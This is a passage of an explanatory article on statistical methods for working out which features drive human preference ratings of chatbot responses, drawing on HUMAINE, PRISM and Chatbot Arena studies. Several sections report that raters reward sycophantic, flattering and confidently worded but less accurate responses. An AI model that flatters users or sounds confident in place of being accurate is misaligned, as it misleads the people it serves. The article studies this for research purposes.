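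Shapley shares are more useful when nobody knows how the properties affect one another. Suppose an analyst replaces the expert's accuracy scores with the rater's own, and the coefficient on length falls to zero. The rater may prefer long answers because they seem more accurate to her, in which case padding an answer would raise its rating. Or she may judge accuracy well and accurate answers may need more words, in which case padding would do nothing. The regression could look the same either way. In both cases, PMVD would give length no credit and the Shapley calculation would give it some. Grömping prefers the Shapley calculation for causal questions because it allows for this uncertainty, but thinks a proper explanatory model is far better than either.

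Zhu and Gu regress exam scores on ability, study time and anxiety in an example where relying on a single measure would mislead. An analyst who looked only at coefficients would dismiss study time, which has a coefficient of zero but a Shapley share of 0.08 out of an R² of 0.66. Anxiety has a coefficient of −0.17 but no correlation with exam scores, so an analyst who looked only at correlations would dismiss it.

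The newer methods seem to do better in simulations. Whittaker, Fouladi and Williams (2002) compared eight measures in *Determining Predictor Importance In Multiple Regression Under Varied Correlational And Distributional Conditions* and found that Budescu's and Johnson's identified the dominant predictor more often than the common ones did. But a simulation needs a definition of the right answer, and Liakhovitski, Bryukhov and Conklin (2010) used Shapley shares in the population as the benchmark when they tested relative weights and a machine-learning method. Such a test measures how well another method approximates Shapley shares, so it can't show whether Shapley shares are the right measure of importance.

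The consultancy Bain prefers plain correlations, because any measure that accounts for the other properties can change when the analyst adds another. In a bank survey with 30 attributes, a random forest ranked "quality" second, but when Bain's analysts duplicated that attribute, neither copy ranked second. Shapley shares have a similar problem. If the analyst in the running example added a second, equivalent measure of length, such as a character count, length's combined share would rise from 32% to 42%, although the rater had not changed. Correlations avoid this, but only because they ignore the overlap between length and accuracy.

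Grömping concludes that none of these measures has a convincing theoretical basis, but that some are useful for a crude assessment. For preference data, reporting coefficients and correlations side by side seems sensible. A large gap between them is a sign that any percentage depends heavily on how the analyst divided the shared part.

### Weights from pairwise choices

Most preference data consist of choices rather than scores. The analyst can still estimate weights by measuring the same features in both responses, subtracting, and using the differences to predict which response won. This is a logistic regression:

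P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w₁ × (length of A − length of B) + w₂ × (accuracy of A − accuracy of B))

Suppose w₁ is 0.3 per 100 words. If two responses are equally accurate and one is 100 words longer, the model predicts that the longer one will win 57% of the time. If it is 200 words longer, the predicted win rate is 65%.

The same formula follows from the Bradley-Terry model if the reward r may depend only on the two named features, through a weighted sum:

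r(response) = w₁ × length + w₂ × accuracy

Subtracting r(B) from r(A) gives the expression inside the logistic regression, and the loss is the same. An analyst who fits this regression is therefore training a tiny Bradley-Terry reward model with one parameter per feature. A full reward model can draw on anything in the prompt and the response, and combine it in ways a weighted sum can't.

If a regression on the named features correctly predicts 60% of held-out choices and a full reward model predicts 70%, raters' choices follow patterns that the features miss. But similar accuracy would not prove that the two models rely on the same things, since a named feature such as length can stand in for an unnamed property that accompanies it.

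When one person judges both responses to the same prompt, the regression compares responses within that prompt, because the subtraction removes everything they share, including the prompt's difficulty and the rater's general leniency. The prompt can still change how much a feature matters. For example, raters may reward length more on requests for explanations than on simple factual questions. To test this, the analyst can multiply the length difference by an indicator for the type of prompt and add the product as another feature.

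The formula has no constant term, so it predicts a 50% chance that raters will prefer A when both responses have the same features. Adding a constant lets the analyst estimate whether raters favour one side of the screen, provided that A is always the response on the same side.

The size of the weights also depends on how consistently people choose. A rater who applies the same standards more erratically will have smaller weights on everything. Comparing the ratio of length weight to accuracy weight across raters is therefore safer than comparing the weights themselves.

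The averaging method also works for logistic regression, which has no ordinary R² to divide. Grömping describes how Chevan and Sutherland extended it to any measure of how well a model fits. For pairwise choices, a natural measure is the reduction in average loss. A model with no features gives each option in a pair a 50% chance and has an average loss of 0.693. Suppose length alone reduces this by 0.033, accuracy alone by 0.053, and both together by 0.063. Length contributes 0.033 if it enters first and 0.010 if it enters second, so its average contribution is 0.0215, or 34% of the total reduction.

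### Weights from scores

When people score responses, as PRISM participants did, the analyst can use linear regression. But people use the scale differently, and a strict rater may happen to see longer responses than a lenient one. Suppose two participants each score two responses:

| Participant | Shorter response | Longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 100 words, score 80 | 300 words, score 90 |
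| Strict | 300 words, score 30 | 500 words, score 40 |

Both participants scored the longer of the two responses they rated 10 points higher for 200 extra words, a slope of 5 points per 100 words. But a single regression line through all four scores falls by 10 points per 100 words, because the strict participant rated the longer pair.

A fixed effect for each conversation solves this problem. It gives every conversation its own constant:

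score of response j in conversation i = aᵢ + w₁ × length + w₂ × accuracy + error

The constant aᵢ absorbs whatever raises or lowers all the scores in a conversation equally, such as the participant's strictness or the topic. Estimating the weights this way is the same as subtracting each conversation's average from its scores and features, then regressing what remains. In the example, this gives the correct slope of 5 points per 100 words. Analysts should also calculate any shares of R² from these adjusted scores. Otherwise, differences between participants will count as variance to explain.

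PRISM's opening turns suit this method because each participant scored up to four responses to the same prompt. Later turns have new prompts, so an analyst who includes them needs a separate constant for each turn to compare only responses to the same prompt. The regression can't estimate the effect of anything that stays the same across those responses, such as the participant's age, and a prompt with only one scored response contributes nothing to the estimates.

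With two responses per conversation, the fixed-effects regression is the same as regressing the difference in scores on the differences in features, with no constant. In this form it closely resembles the logistic version. If a rater privately scores both responses and picks the higher one, and the difference between the random errors in her two scores follows a standard logistic distribution, then her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with the same weights.

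The main practical difference is that linear regression uses the size of the gap between scores. A gap of 60 points affects the estimates more than a gap of 5, which is helpful if large gaps reflect strong preferences. But some people spread their scores across the whole slider while others stay between 70 and 90, and a fixed effect doesn't correct for this because it removes only differences in average level. The analyst can divide each person's scores by their standard deviation, or convert the scores into pairwise choices and use logistic regression. Converting them discards the size of each preference, which developers also usually discard when they train a reward model.

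## What an importance weight assumes

A regression on ratings produces weights even when the data cannot support them. The meaning of a weight depends on which responses the raters saw, how the analyst measured each response's properties, and how raters combine them into a rating.

HUMAINE, a project in which members of the public compare chatbots, illustrates most of what can go wrong. Participants send the same messages to two anonymous models, then say which was better on task performance, communication style, fluidity and trust, and which was better overall. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers data up to June 2026, with 51 models, 23,707 people in the UK and US, and 50,769 votes that picked a winner. The analysts had language models score each conversation for features such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users regardless of merit), and used the scores to predict the votes.

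Prolific sells access to human raters, so its business benefits from the finding that software predicts their choices poorly. It also doesn't release the conversations, so outsiders can't rescore them.

### Enough variation

A yes-or-no property that is unrelated to the others explains a share p(1 − p) × d² of the variance in ratings, where p is how often it occurs and d is its effect in standard deviations of the ratings. If an insult lowers a response's rating by two standard deviations, but only 1 response in 200 contains one, insults explain 0.005 × 0.995 × 4, or about 2%, of the variance. Length would explain as much if a response one standard deviation longer than average scored 0.14 standard deviations higher. An analyst who ranked properties by explained variance would then rank insults and length about equally, even though an insult has a much larger effect on the response that contains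 it.

If insults occurred in 1 response in 20 and nothing else changed, they would explain about 16% of the variance in ratings. If they occurred in half of all responses, they would explain about half. Raters would dislike insults equally in each case, so the coefficient in rating points would stay the same. But the estimate of that coefficient would be imprecise if insults were rare. At a rate of 1 in 200, a sample of 1,000 responses would contain about five with insults, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from roughly −2.9 to −1.1 standard deviations. It is better to deliberately add faulty responses to the sample, report the coefficient, and state separately how often the fault occurs in ordinary use.

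Safety may have this problem in HUMAINE. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), an earlier paper by Prolific staff, reports that participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in only 10%. Ties on a criterion can't help explain which model won. The researchers suggest that the models had become similarly safe, or that open-ended conversations rarely brought out differences. Safety seldom comes up in a chat about sport or cooking, so a low weight on it in such data would not show that people don't care about it.

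Even the scores for substance varied little. GPT-4.1 rated how far each conversation achieved the user's goal, and gave 92.6% of conversations a 4 ("fully met") or a 5 ("exceeded"). If the newer report's scores are spread similarly, its weight on goal achievement mostly reflects choices between good and very good answers. The project also narrows the differences between responses by pairing models whose matchups are hardest to predict, which is efficient for ranking models but poor for learning how people react to a bad answer.

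### Attributes that move together

When two properties are strongly correlated, few responses have one without the other, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. At a correlation of 0.70, the standard error of each coefficient is 1.4 times what it would be if the properties were unrelated. At 0.95, it is 3.2 times what it would be, and the analyst needs about ten times as many ratings to reach the same precision as with unrelated properties.

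Petrova and colleagues met an extreme case in a pilot study, in which 514 people tried six models and rated them on 30 scales. The researchers tried to fit five underlying factors to the scores and got a correlation of 1.006 between "task effectiveness" and "reasoning". A real correlation can't exceed 1, so participants had not distinguished the two in their scores, and no formula for dividing R² could have recovered the distinction.

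They settled on four broader dimensions, which is the right response when nobody needs separate weights. Dropping overlapping attributes is riskier. In Bain's bank survey, regression selected 7 of the 30 attributes, and the company warns that some of the other 23 were dropped because they resembled the ones selected. A manager who saw only the final list might think those attributes didn't matter. A developer who needs separate weights for accuracy and length has to collect short accurate answers and long inaccurate ones.

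### Drivers left out

Omitting a property biases the weights on any included properties that are correlated with it. In the example with accuracy and length, leaving out accuracy raises length's standardised coefficient from 0.098 to 0.40 (0.098 + 0.431 × 0.70), because length takes over part of accuracy's weight.

HUMAINE has examples with and without this bias. Prolific found that a response scoring one standard deviation higher than its rival on engagement had 1.31 times the odds of winning. The odds ratio fell to 1.23 when the analysts controlled for goal achievement, so part of engagement's apparent effect came from its correlation with goal achievement. The ratio for sycophancy didn't change, because sycophancy was almost uncorrelated with goal achievement (0.04).

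The model that wrote the response may be another omitted driver. Some models are better in ways that nobody measured, and each has its own tendencies. Prolific therefore estimated the odds ratios twice, once from the pooled votes and once with a Bradley-Terry strength for each model. The win rates below are for a response with a one-standard-deviation advantage in an otherwise even comparison.

| Feature | Pooled odds ratio | Win rate | Within-model odds ratio | Win rate |
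|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (goal achievement) | 1.49 | 60% | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 57% | 1.12 | 53% |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 48% | 0.96 | 49% |

On the regression's logarithmic scale, controlling for the model removes about 60% of the weight on sycophancy and 38% of the weight on substance. Prolific attributes the drop for sycophancy to "weak models that happen to be sycophantic", but it seems that such models would have the opposite effect. Their responses would often lose for other reasons, so pooling the models would make sycophancy look less rewarding than it is. Pooling would inflate the weight only if the stronger model in a pair tended to be the more sycophantic one.

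The "true size" of the effect may not be 1.12, though Prolific assumes it is. If a model wins partly because it flatters everyone, its estimated strength includes that advantage, so controlling for strength removes that part of the effect. The within-model ratio is still more useful for training, where a reward model usually compares responses from the same language model.

An analyst can't list everything that influences ratings, but she can compare responses to the same prompt, add the source of each response to the regression, and calculate how strongly an unmeasured property would have to correlate with both length and ratings to explain the weight on length.

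### Measures that match what raters perceive

HUMAINE's weight on sycophancy applies to a language model's scores for sycophancy, and language models can judge attributes quite differently from people. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three people judged whether facts about a user were relevant to a prompt. They judged the facts relevant about 20% of the time, while language models given the task did so 40–60% of the time.

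The choice of scorer can also change which attribute appears most influential. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) used attribute scores to predict people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two chatbots. The most influential attribute was plausibility when GPT-4o did the scoring, correctness when Gemini or OLMo did, and completeness when humans did. The human scorers were three of the paper's authors, not the voters, so their scores may not match what the voters noticed either.

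Random error in the scores can also distort the weights. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two OpenAI models the same comparisons 50 times each and found that their verdicts flipped in 13.6% of trials on average. Suppose half the variance in our example's accuracy scores is random noise, while length is a word count and has no error. The coefficient on accuracy falls from 0.431 to 0.206, and the one on length rises from 0.098 to 0.298. Length now looks more important than accuracy, although the rater's judgements haven't changed. A poor text proxy, like those Chen and colleagues used for PRISM, could have the same effect.

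Scorers who know the outcome can introduce a different error. Prolific showed a language model which response had won, asked it to explain why, and turned its explanations into features such as "cites named sources" and "commits to a recommendation". The explanations sounded convincing, but when Prolific had the features scored again without revealing the winner, adding them made predictions 1.4 percentage points worse. Prolific concludes that the explanations were rationalisations, though the blind scores may also have been too noisy to help.

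Raters can also react to a property without recognising it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. Participants preferred the sycophantic responses, according to Mountain View Voice (2026), but Stanford University (2026) reports that they called sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI objective at the same rate. A regression on sycophancy scores could correctly show that raters prefer flattering responses, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude that they were looking for flattery.

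An analyst can guard against these problems by scoring features before seeing the votes, scoring a sample twice to estimate the noise, and asking some raters how they perceive the same responses. If the raters' answers barely correlate with the automated scores, the analyst should name the weight after the measure rather than the attribute.

### Attribute scores without a halo

Using raters' own attribute scores avoids the mismatch in perception but introduces the halo effect. If a rater's accuracy score partly reflects her overall verdict, regressing the verdict on that score is partly circular. Petrova and colleagues cite a related finding by Hosking and others that assertive writing biases human feedback.

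The order of the questions can make this worse. In a small study from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven raters gave their overall preference on 23 pairs of responses before judging particular attributes. The researchers acknowledge that the first answer may have anchored the later ones. Asking about attributes first doesn't remove the problem, since a rater can form an overall impression before she answers anything.

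In HUMAINE, a single factor explains 65% of the variance in the five ratings. If every pair of ratings had the same correlation, that correlation would be between about 0.56 and 0.65, depending on the type of factor analysis. Prolific interprets the factor as a halo effect, but good models may really be better at several things at once, and factor analysis can't distinguish between the two explanations. Any halo is only partial, because in about 17% of decisive votes at least one dimension favoured the losing model.

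A researcher can measure the halo by having one group score the attributes and another give the overall verdicts, so that an impression peculiar to one rater can't raise both. She can also insert a factual error without changing the style and see whether style ratings fall. A language model that does the scoring may also be subject to the halo. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that telling a language model that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model shifted its assessments by 12–13 percentage points.

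HUMAINE's substance scores may also reflect the raters' own reactions. The instructions that Petrova and colleagues published require GPT-4.1 to give the lowest score for goal achievement when "User is explicit about failure or abandons". A participant's complaints during the chat could therefore both lower the substance score and predict the participant's later vote. If Prolific kept those instructions for the newer analysis, the weight on substance is partly a weight on the displeasure that raters expressed.

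### The 65% factor and the 66% limit

Prolific's best predictors picked the winner in about 66% of decisive votes. Changing the statistical method made almost no difference, and having a language model read both responses and choose a winner changed accuracy by only about a point. Prolific argues that if a rating is mostly one overall judgement, a predictor can at best recover that judgement, so the 65% of variance that the factor analysis attributes to it "acts as a natural ceiling on accuracy". It thinks the match between the two percentages is probably not a coincidence.

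The similarity between the two percentages is probably a coincidence, because the 65% measures how closely one person's five answers about the same pair of models correlate, while the 66% measures how often features of the conversation predict one of those answers. If raters tossed a coin and copied the result into all five boxes, one factor would explain 100% of the variance, but no predictor could do better than 50%. If raters' five answers were unrelated, and their overall choice always went to the response with more correct facts, the largest factor would explain only about 20% of the variance, but a program that counted correct facts would predict that choice every time.

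The scales differ as well, since guessing gives an accuracy of 50% while five unrelated ratings give a largest factor of 20%. Suppose that the features captured the general factor perfectly, and that this factor explained 65% of the variance in how strongly people preferred one model overall. If both were normally distributed and centred on zero, accuracy would be:

½ + arcsin(√0.65)/π = 0.80

Even on these generous assumptions, the maximum accuracy would be 80% rather than 66%. By the same formula, 66% accuracy implies that the features explain about 23% of the variance in preference.

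Raters' inconsistency limits how accurately anyone can predict their choices. Suppose a rater has a 66% chance of picking the response she tends to favour in every pair. Nobody could predict more than 66% of her choices, and if she judged the same pairs afresh, she would repeat 0.66² + 0.34² = 55% of them. If she were certain about some pairs and chose at random on the rest, the same 66% ceiling would mean she repeated 66% of her choices. So inconsistency alone could explain Prolific's limit if people repeated between 55% and 66% of their choices. If they repeated 80%, the ceiling would be between 80% and 89%, and better features or more information about the rater could improve the predictions a lot.

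Prolific hasn't yet run a repeat study and doesn't claim that the unexplained votes are noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small repeat study in which ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. Choices they had first marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. That fits Prolific's observation that its predictors fail mainly on close calls, though ten people are too few to estimate the ceiling.

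### One set of weights for everyone

A basic regression gives every rater the same weights on every request. If length helps on some requests and hurts on others, its average weight could be zero. The odds ratio of 0.96 for verbosity in HUMAINE may average out opposing effects in the same way. Prolific reports that participants praised the most detailed models for being thorough but also complained about their "walls of text".

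Weights may also vary by subject. Votes in which participants trusted the losing model more were concentrated in health, law, relationships and religion. People may give trust less weight on those subjects, which would be worrying, or differences in trust may be easier to see there. An analyst can check whether the weight differs by letting it vary by subject.

Differences between people are harder to capture. Prolific classified votes by whether the rating on each dimension matched the overall choice, contradicted it or was a tie. On average, people were 2.7 times as likely to repeat a pattern as chance would predict. Age, country, education and ethnicity had almost no relation to these patterns, so separate regressions for each demographic group would miss most of the variation. Some of the repetition may reflect habits in filling in forms, such as ticking "tie" whenever in doubt, rather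 than stable priorities.

A multilevel model handles this better because it gives each rater her own weights but pulls them towards the average when she has made few judgements. It still needs plenty of judgements from at least some people. Only 2,386 HUMAINE participants made five or more comparisons, and five are too few to estimate one person's weights on a dozen features.

Weights can also change with the models that people compare. Prolific estimates that the share of contests decided on surface qualities such as length and flattery has risen from 6.6% towards 9%. It attributes the rise to models becoming closer in substance, so that surface qualities decide more near-ties, and not to a change in taste. Estimating weights on some models and testing them on newer ones would show how well the weights carry over.

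### Attributes that add up

A weighted sum lets a strength on one criterion make up for any weakness on another. A rater may not judge that way. She might refuse to reward an answer that gives a dangerous drug dose, however well it is written.

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that when criteria interact in this way, a linear regression can reverse their order of importance. Suppose a rater gives 100 to responses that are accurate and clear, 20 to those that are accurate but unclear, and 0 to all inaccurate ones. Accuracy matters more to her, since she scores an accurate but unclear response above a clear but inaccurate one. Suppose also that 80% of the responses are accurate, 50% are clear, and the two properties are independent.

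- Accuracy adds 100 points when the response is clear and 20 when it isn't. Half the responses are clear, so its coefficient is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60.
- Clarity adds 80 points when the response is accurate and nothing otherwise. As 80% are accurate, its coefficient is 0.8 × 80 = 64.

The regression ranks clarity first because most of the responses were accurate, so clarity could affect people's preferences more often than accuracy could. More data from the same mix of responses would not correct the ranking.

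Kitch and Shah propose a more flexible method that can fit any function in which improving a criterion never lowers the score. It penalizes departures from a weighted sum and uses held-out data to set the size of the penalty. In simulations where the lowest criterion alone determined the score, linear regression had about 1.2 times the method's average error with 50 ratings and over 13 times with 1,000. The gain on real hotel reviews was smaller. The method cut the avoidable error by up to 69%, but this error was small compared with the noise in the reviews.

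The assumption that more is never worse suits accuracy and clarity but not length. The analyst can handle length by grouping responses into bands of word counts and estimating a separate effect for each band. If she suspects a veto, she can check whether good style still raises the rating when the response contains a serious error. A model that predicts ratings accurately on average can still miss a veto, because one that applies to 1 response in 200 hardly affects the average.

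Prolific's HUMAINE results hint at non-additive judgement. The models at the top of the table mostly did well on every dimension without leading any, while those that led a dimension usually finished lower. Raters may punish weaknesses more than they reward strengths, but a simple sum of the dimension scores would also favour models that are good at everything, so the table is consistent with either explanation.

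### From prediction to cause

All the remedies so far improve a regression on responses that models happened to write. A long response will still differ from a short one in ways nobody measured, so a researcher has to control which responses are long to learn whether length itself changes a rating.

Social scientists do this with conjoint experiments. The researcher randomises all of each option's attributes together, such as a political candidate's party, education and region, and asks people to choose (*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, 2026). A factorial design includes every combination of attributes. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) used one in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* to study how a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, assesses freelancers. They built 10,800 profiles from every combination of skills, experience, daily rate, reputation, name and other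 attributes, and matched each profile with 16 project descriptions.

In real profiles, experienced freelancers probably tend to have better reputations and higher rates, but in the synthetic ones, each level of experience appears equally often with every reputation and rate. None of the chosen attributes is rare or overlaps with another, and nothing left out can be correlated with them. Each coefficient is therefore the average causal effect of changing that attribute. Too little experience lowered a freelancer's rating by 2.25 points on a ten-point scale, no record on the platform lowered it by 1.2, and badly mismatched skills lowered it by 0.7.

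The regression had an R² of 0.90, far higher than anyone should expect from human raters. The judge was a single language model that gave the same score on all three runs for more than 97% of the pairs. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with human recruiters but haven't done so.

The researchers acknowledge that the design is less realistic because their profiles don't occur in real-world proportions. Their coefficients are averages over an invented mix of freelancers, so any percentage of explained variance would also depend on that mix. Even with randomised profiles, the weights depend on the task. When the same model ranked three candidates side by side instead of scoring them one at a time, skills became by far the most important attribute, and names and education gained weight. If human raters behave similarly, datasets of choices and scores from the same people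 could yield different causal weights.

Changing one property at a time is harder in chatbot responses than in profiles, because adding detail usually adds length. Researchers can use counterfactual pairs, two versions of a response that differ in one property and as little else as possible. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes 30 pairs of scientific abstracts in which one version had many of the words that chatbots overuse and the other had few. The versions averaged 105 and 104 words, so length could not explain a preference. Other small differences remained, and the researchers warn that detecting such a subtle effect can take a very large number of ratings. Scoring edited pairs with a reward model costs much less than collecting human ratings, but it tests the reward model rather than the people whose preferences trained it.

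Randomly assigning whole responses or systems is easier, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a single feature. In one of the sycophancy experiments described in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, people read responses from either a sycophantic model or one told to be critical but polite. The difference in their reactions is a causal effect of the two models' responses, but it may include effects of tone or detail that came with the criticism. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of deploying one system rather than another from the effect of a single feature, such as incivility.

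*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) suggests having two models answer each prompt, showing the user one answer at random, and recording the features of both. Choosing the answer at random keeps demanding users or difficult prompts from getting one model's answers more often. Random choice doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of detail if the longer answer is also the more detailed one.

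*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026), a trial registered in May 2026, comes closest to separating an attribute from raters' ability to perceive it. The researchers plan to have 800 Americans answer multiple-choice questions and rate an AI response to 30 of them. They will randomly vary whether each response is correct and whether it agrees with the participant. Each response comes in one of ten pre-written styles, so that correct answers don't systematically sound better. Half the participants will learn the right answer before rating the response, and half afterwards.

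The registration contains no results, but the comparison would help interpret the ratings of someone who says that accuracy matters most. If wrong answers that agree with participants get high ratings only from people who don't know the truth, those people probably wanted accuracy and couldn't recognise it. If people who know the answer is wrong also rate it highly, they are rewarding agreement itself.

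## What derived weights show in preference datasets

Since 2023, several research groups have estimated weights from raters' pooled judgements. Refusals and layout often have large weights. Factual errors tend to have smaller weights than people's stated priorities would suggest, partly because raters miss errors and partly because of how researchers measured them.

### Errors and refusals

For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 responses to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the source datasets. One group of crowdworkers scored each response from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same responses for ten types of error. The researchers instructed the checkers to look facts up on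 Wikipedia or Google and paid them twice as much per pair as the scorers, who had no such instruction.

The researchers then predicted the scores from the errors with a Lasso, a linear regression that penalises large weights and sets small ones to zero. Each weight is the number of points that an error takes off the score. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much smaller ones. Harmful content, bad grammar, self-contradiction and acting outside a chatbot's role had weights of zero. These four were also the rarest errors, each appearing in 0.3% to 1.6% of responses on average.

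Hosking and colleagues expect that harm and bad grammar would matter if they were more common. The Lasso penalty probably increased the effect of their rarity. With the paper's penalty setting (0.01) and the scaling that common software uses, an error type unrelated to the others loses about 0.01/(p(1 − p)) points of weight, where p is the share of responses that contain it. Factual errors, at 6%, lose less than 0.2 points. Refusals, at 1.9%, lose about 0.5 and still had the largest weight. Harmful content, at 0.3%, loses 3.6 points, so it could have a nonzero weight only if it lowered a response's score by nearly the full range from 5 to 1. Its zero weight is therefore not evidence of how raters feel about harm.

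The penalty can't explain the small weight on factual errors, but mistakes by the crowdworkers who checked for them might. In a later sample, the researchers found factual errors in 20.3% of ordinary responses, while crowdworkers reported them in 4.3%. Missed errors alone would not lower the weight much. If every reported error was real, about 17% of the responses that passed the check would also contain one, and the difference in score between the two groups would still be 83% of an error's true effect. If half the reported errors were false alarms, the difference would be only 31% of that effect. Some false alarms are likely, because crowdworkers agreed with one another less about factuality than about any other type of error.

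The scorers may also have missed the errors, since nobody had asked them to look anything up. In either case, the weight doesn't show that they would tolerate an error they knew about.

To test whether the checkers could judge each criterion separately, the researchers included some responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated these responses below the other response in the pair over 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. The checkers correctly marked the mismatched responses as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt. A bad overall impression seems to have led the checkers to expect other faults, which is the halo effect.

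The checkers also gave overall scores, which correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the other group's scores did. Using one group for both tasks would probably have produced larger weights.

### Confidence as a sign of accuracy

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues collected 1,500 responses from five models. They varied the style with a hidden instruction to sound cautious and uncertain, authoritative and persuasive, simple, or complex. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the responses themselves. The table excludes refusals.

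| Hidden instruction | Responses in which crowdworkers found factual errors | Responses in which the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the responses where the researchers found the most. In lens model terms, the crowdworkers treated confidence as a sign of accuracy, although the more confident responses were less accurate.

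The researchers' percentages correspond to only 6, 12 and 14 faulty responses in groups of about 50 to 60, so the true error rates are uncertain. The researchers also knew what they were testing. The instructions changed more than the tone, since the cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. Even so, if the cautious responses did contain fewer errors, crowdworkers had no good reason to report more errors in them.

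Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality (0.68). Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the causation could run in either direction, because people may perceive a good answer as more assertive.

### What Chatbot Arena voters reward

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, analysed about 5,200 votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts. GPT-4-Turbo scored the responses on 28 properties, such as clarity, humour and severe errors, and a program counted the words. For each pair, the researchers recorded whether response A was better (+1), worse (−1) or equal (0) on each property. They then predicted the votes from these comparisons with a Bayesian logistic regression, which starts by assuming that every weight is close to zero and adjusts the weights to fit the data. They fitted it separately for 11 types of request and converted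 each weight into the probability that a response wins if it is better on that property alone.

People had a 62.9% chance of preferring the response with fewer severe errors, averaged across request types. The chance was 52.5% for moderate errors and 49.0% for minor ones. For GPT-4-Turbo's judgments of the same pairs, the figures were 76.2%, 58.0% and 50.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than advanced language models are.

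Avoiding severe errors still had the largest weight of any property in people's votes for four types of request, including exam questions and factual questions. The comparison also favours GPT-4-Turbo, because it identified the errors as well as casting its own votes. An error it missed could not count against it, but a person who noticed that error and voted accordingly would seem to be voting for some other reason. Four of the paper's authors checked a sample and agreed with 160 of the 188 errors that GPT-4-Turbo had listed.

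Voters clearly disliked responses that admitted limits. This property had one of the three lowest weights in 14 of the 16 groups of requests. Its definition includes statements like "I cannot do something", so it covers refusals as well as modesty, and the result fits the large weight on refusals in the crowdworkers' scores. Harmlessness also often ranked near the bottom, but responses averaged 2.90 out of 3 on it, which left little variation from which to estimate a weight.

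In the 388 pairs where the user had expressed a view or preference, supporting it had the largest weight. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and others, 2023) had already linked preference data to sycophancy. Li and colleagues cite it as an earlier regression analysis of what drives human preferences, and Hosking and colleagues summarise it as finding that training on preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy.

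The 2024 result is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it seems. In the paper's worked example, a user asks for a day in Paris with vegan meals and no museums, and GPT-4-Turbo labels both wishes as "stances". A response that recommends a museum ignores the request, so the weight on supporting stances partly measures whether the response did what the user asked. To measure sycophancy, an analyst would have to restrict the property to claims that can be true or false.

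The researchers also tested whether the weights could predict the effect of changing a response. They instructed four models to write with either the three properties that people liked most or the three they liked least, and two of the researchers compared the results with GPT-4-Turbo's ordinary answers to 80 questions. The disliked properties lowered the models' win rates by between 2.5 and 20 percentage points. The liked ones raised them by at most 3.75 points, or three questions out of 80, and made no difference for two of the models. The weights seem to have predicted the effect of disliked properties better than that of liked ones, though there were only two judges and both knew the hypothesis.

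### Finding features in the data

The analyses so far began with a list of properties that researchers had chosen, so they could only find what someone had thought to measure. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extract the list from the responses instead:

1. They convert each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
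2. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct these differences from 32 features. On average only about four can be active for any pair, which pushes each feature towards one recognisable kind of difference.
3. They show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong and ask what distinguishes the responses. The answer, such as "uses emojis", becomes the feature's name.
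4. A second language model applies the name to 300 other pairs. If its labels don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, the researchers discard the feature.
5. For each remaining feature, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the votes from that feature and the difference in length.

The votes don't enter until the last step, so the features can't be after-the-fact explanations of who won.

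In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked GPT-4o why the winner had won in 18,319 Chatbot Arena votes, then merged its 4,469 different reasons into 21 categories. GPT-4o cited clarity in 48% of votes, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%. These percentages measure how often it gave each reason, not how much the reason influenced voters. Like the language model in Prolific's failed attempt to explain HUMAINE votes, GPT-4o knew the winner, so it may have invented sensible reasons for choices that people made on other grounds.

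Their human check doesn't rule this out. They told 50 participants that a separate group had preferred one of two responses, and asked them to choose the reason from six options. Participants chose GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" about 8% of the time. This suggests the reasons are plausible, but Nisbett and Wilson argued that outsiders can produce plausible reasons without knowing what influenced a judgement. A better test would name the losing response as the winner in half the cases. If GPT-4o and the participants explained these false results just as readily, their explanations of the real results would be weak evidence of why the group preferred those responses.

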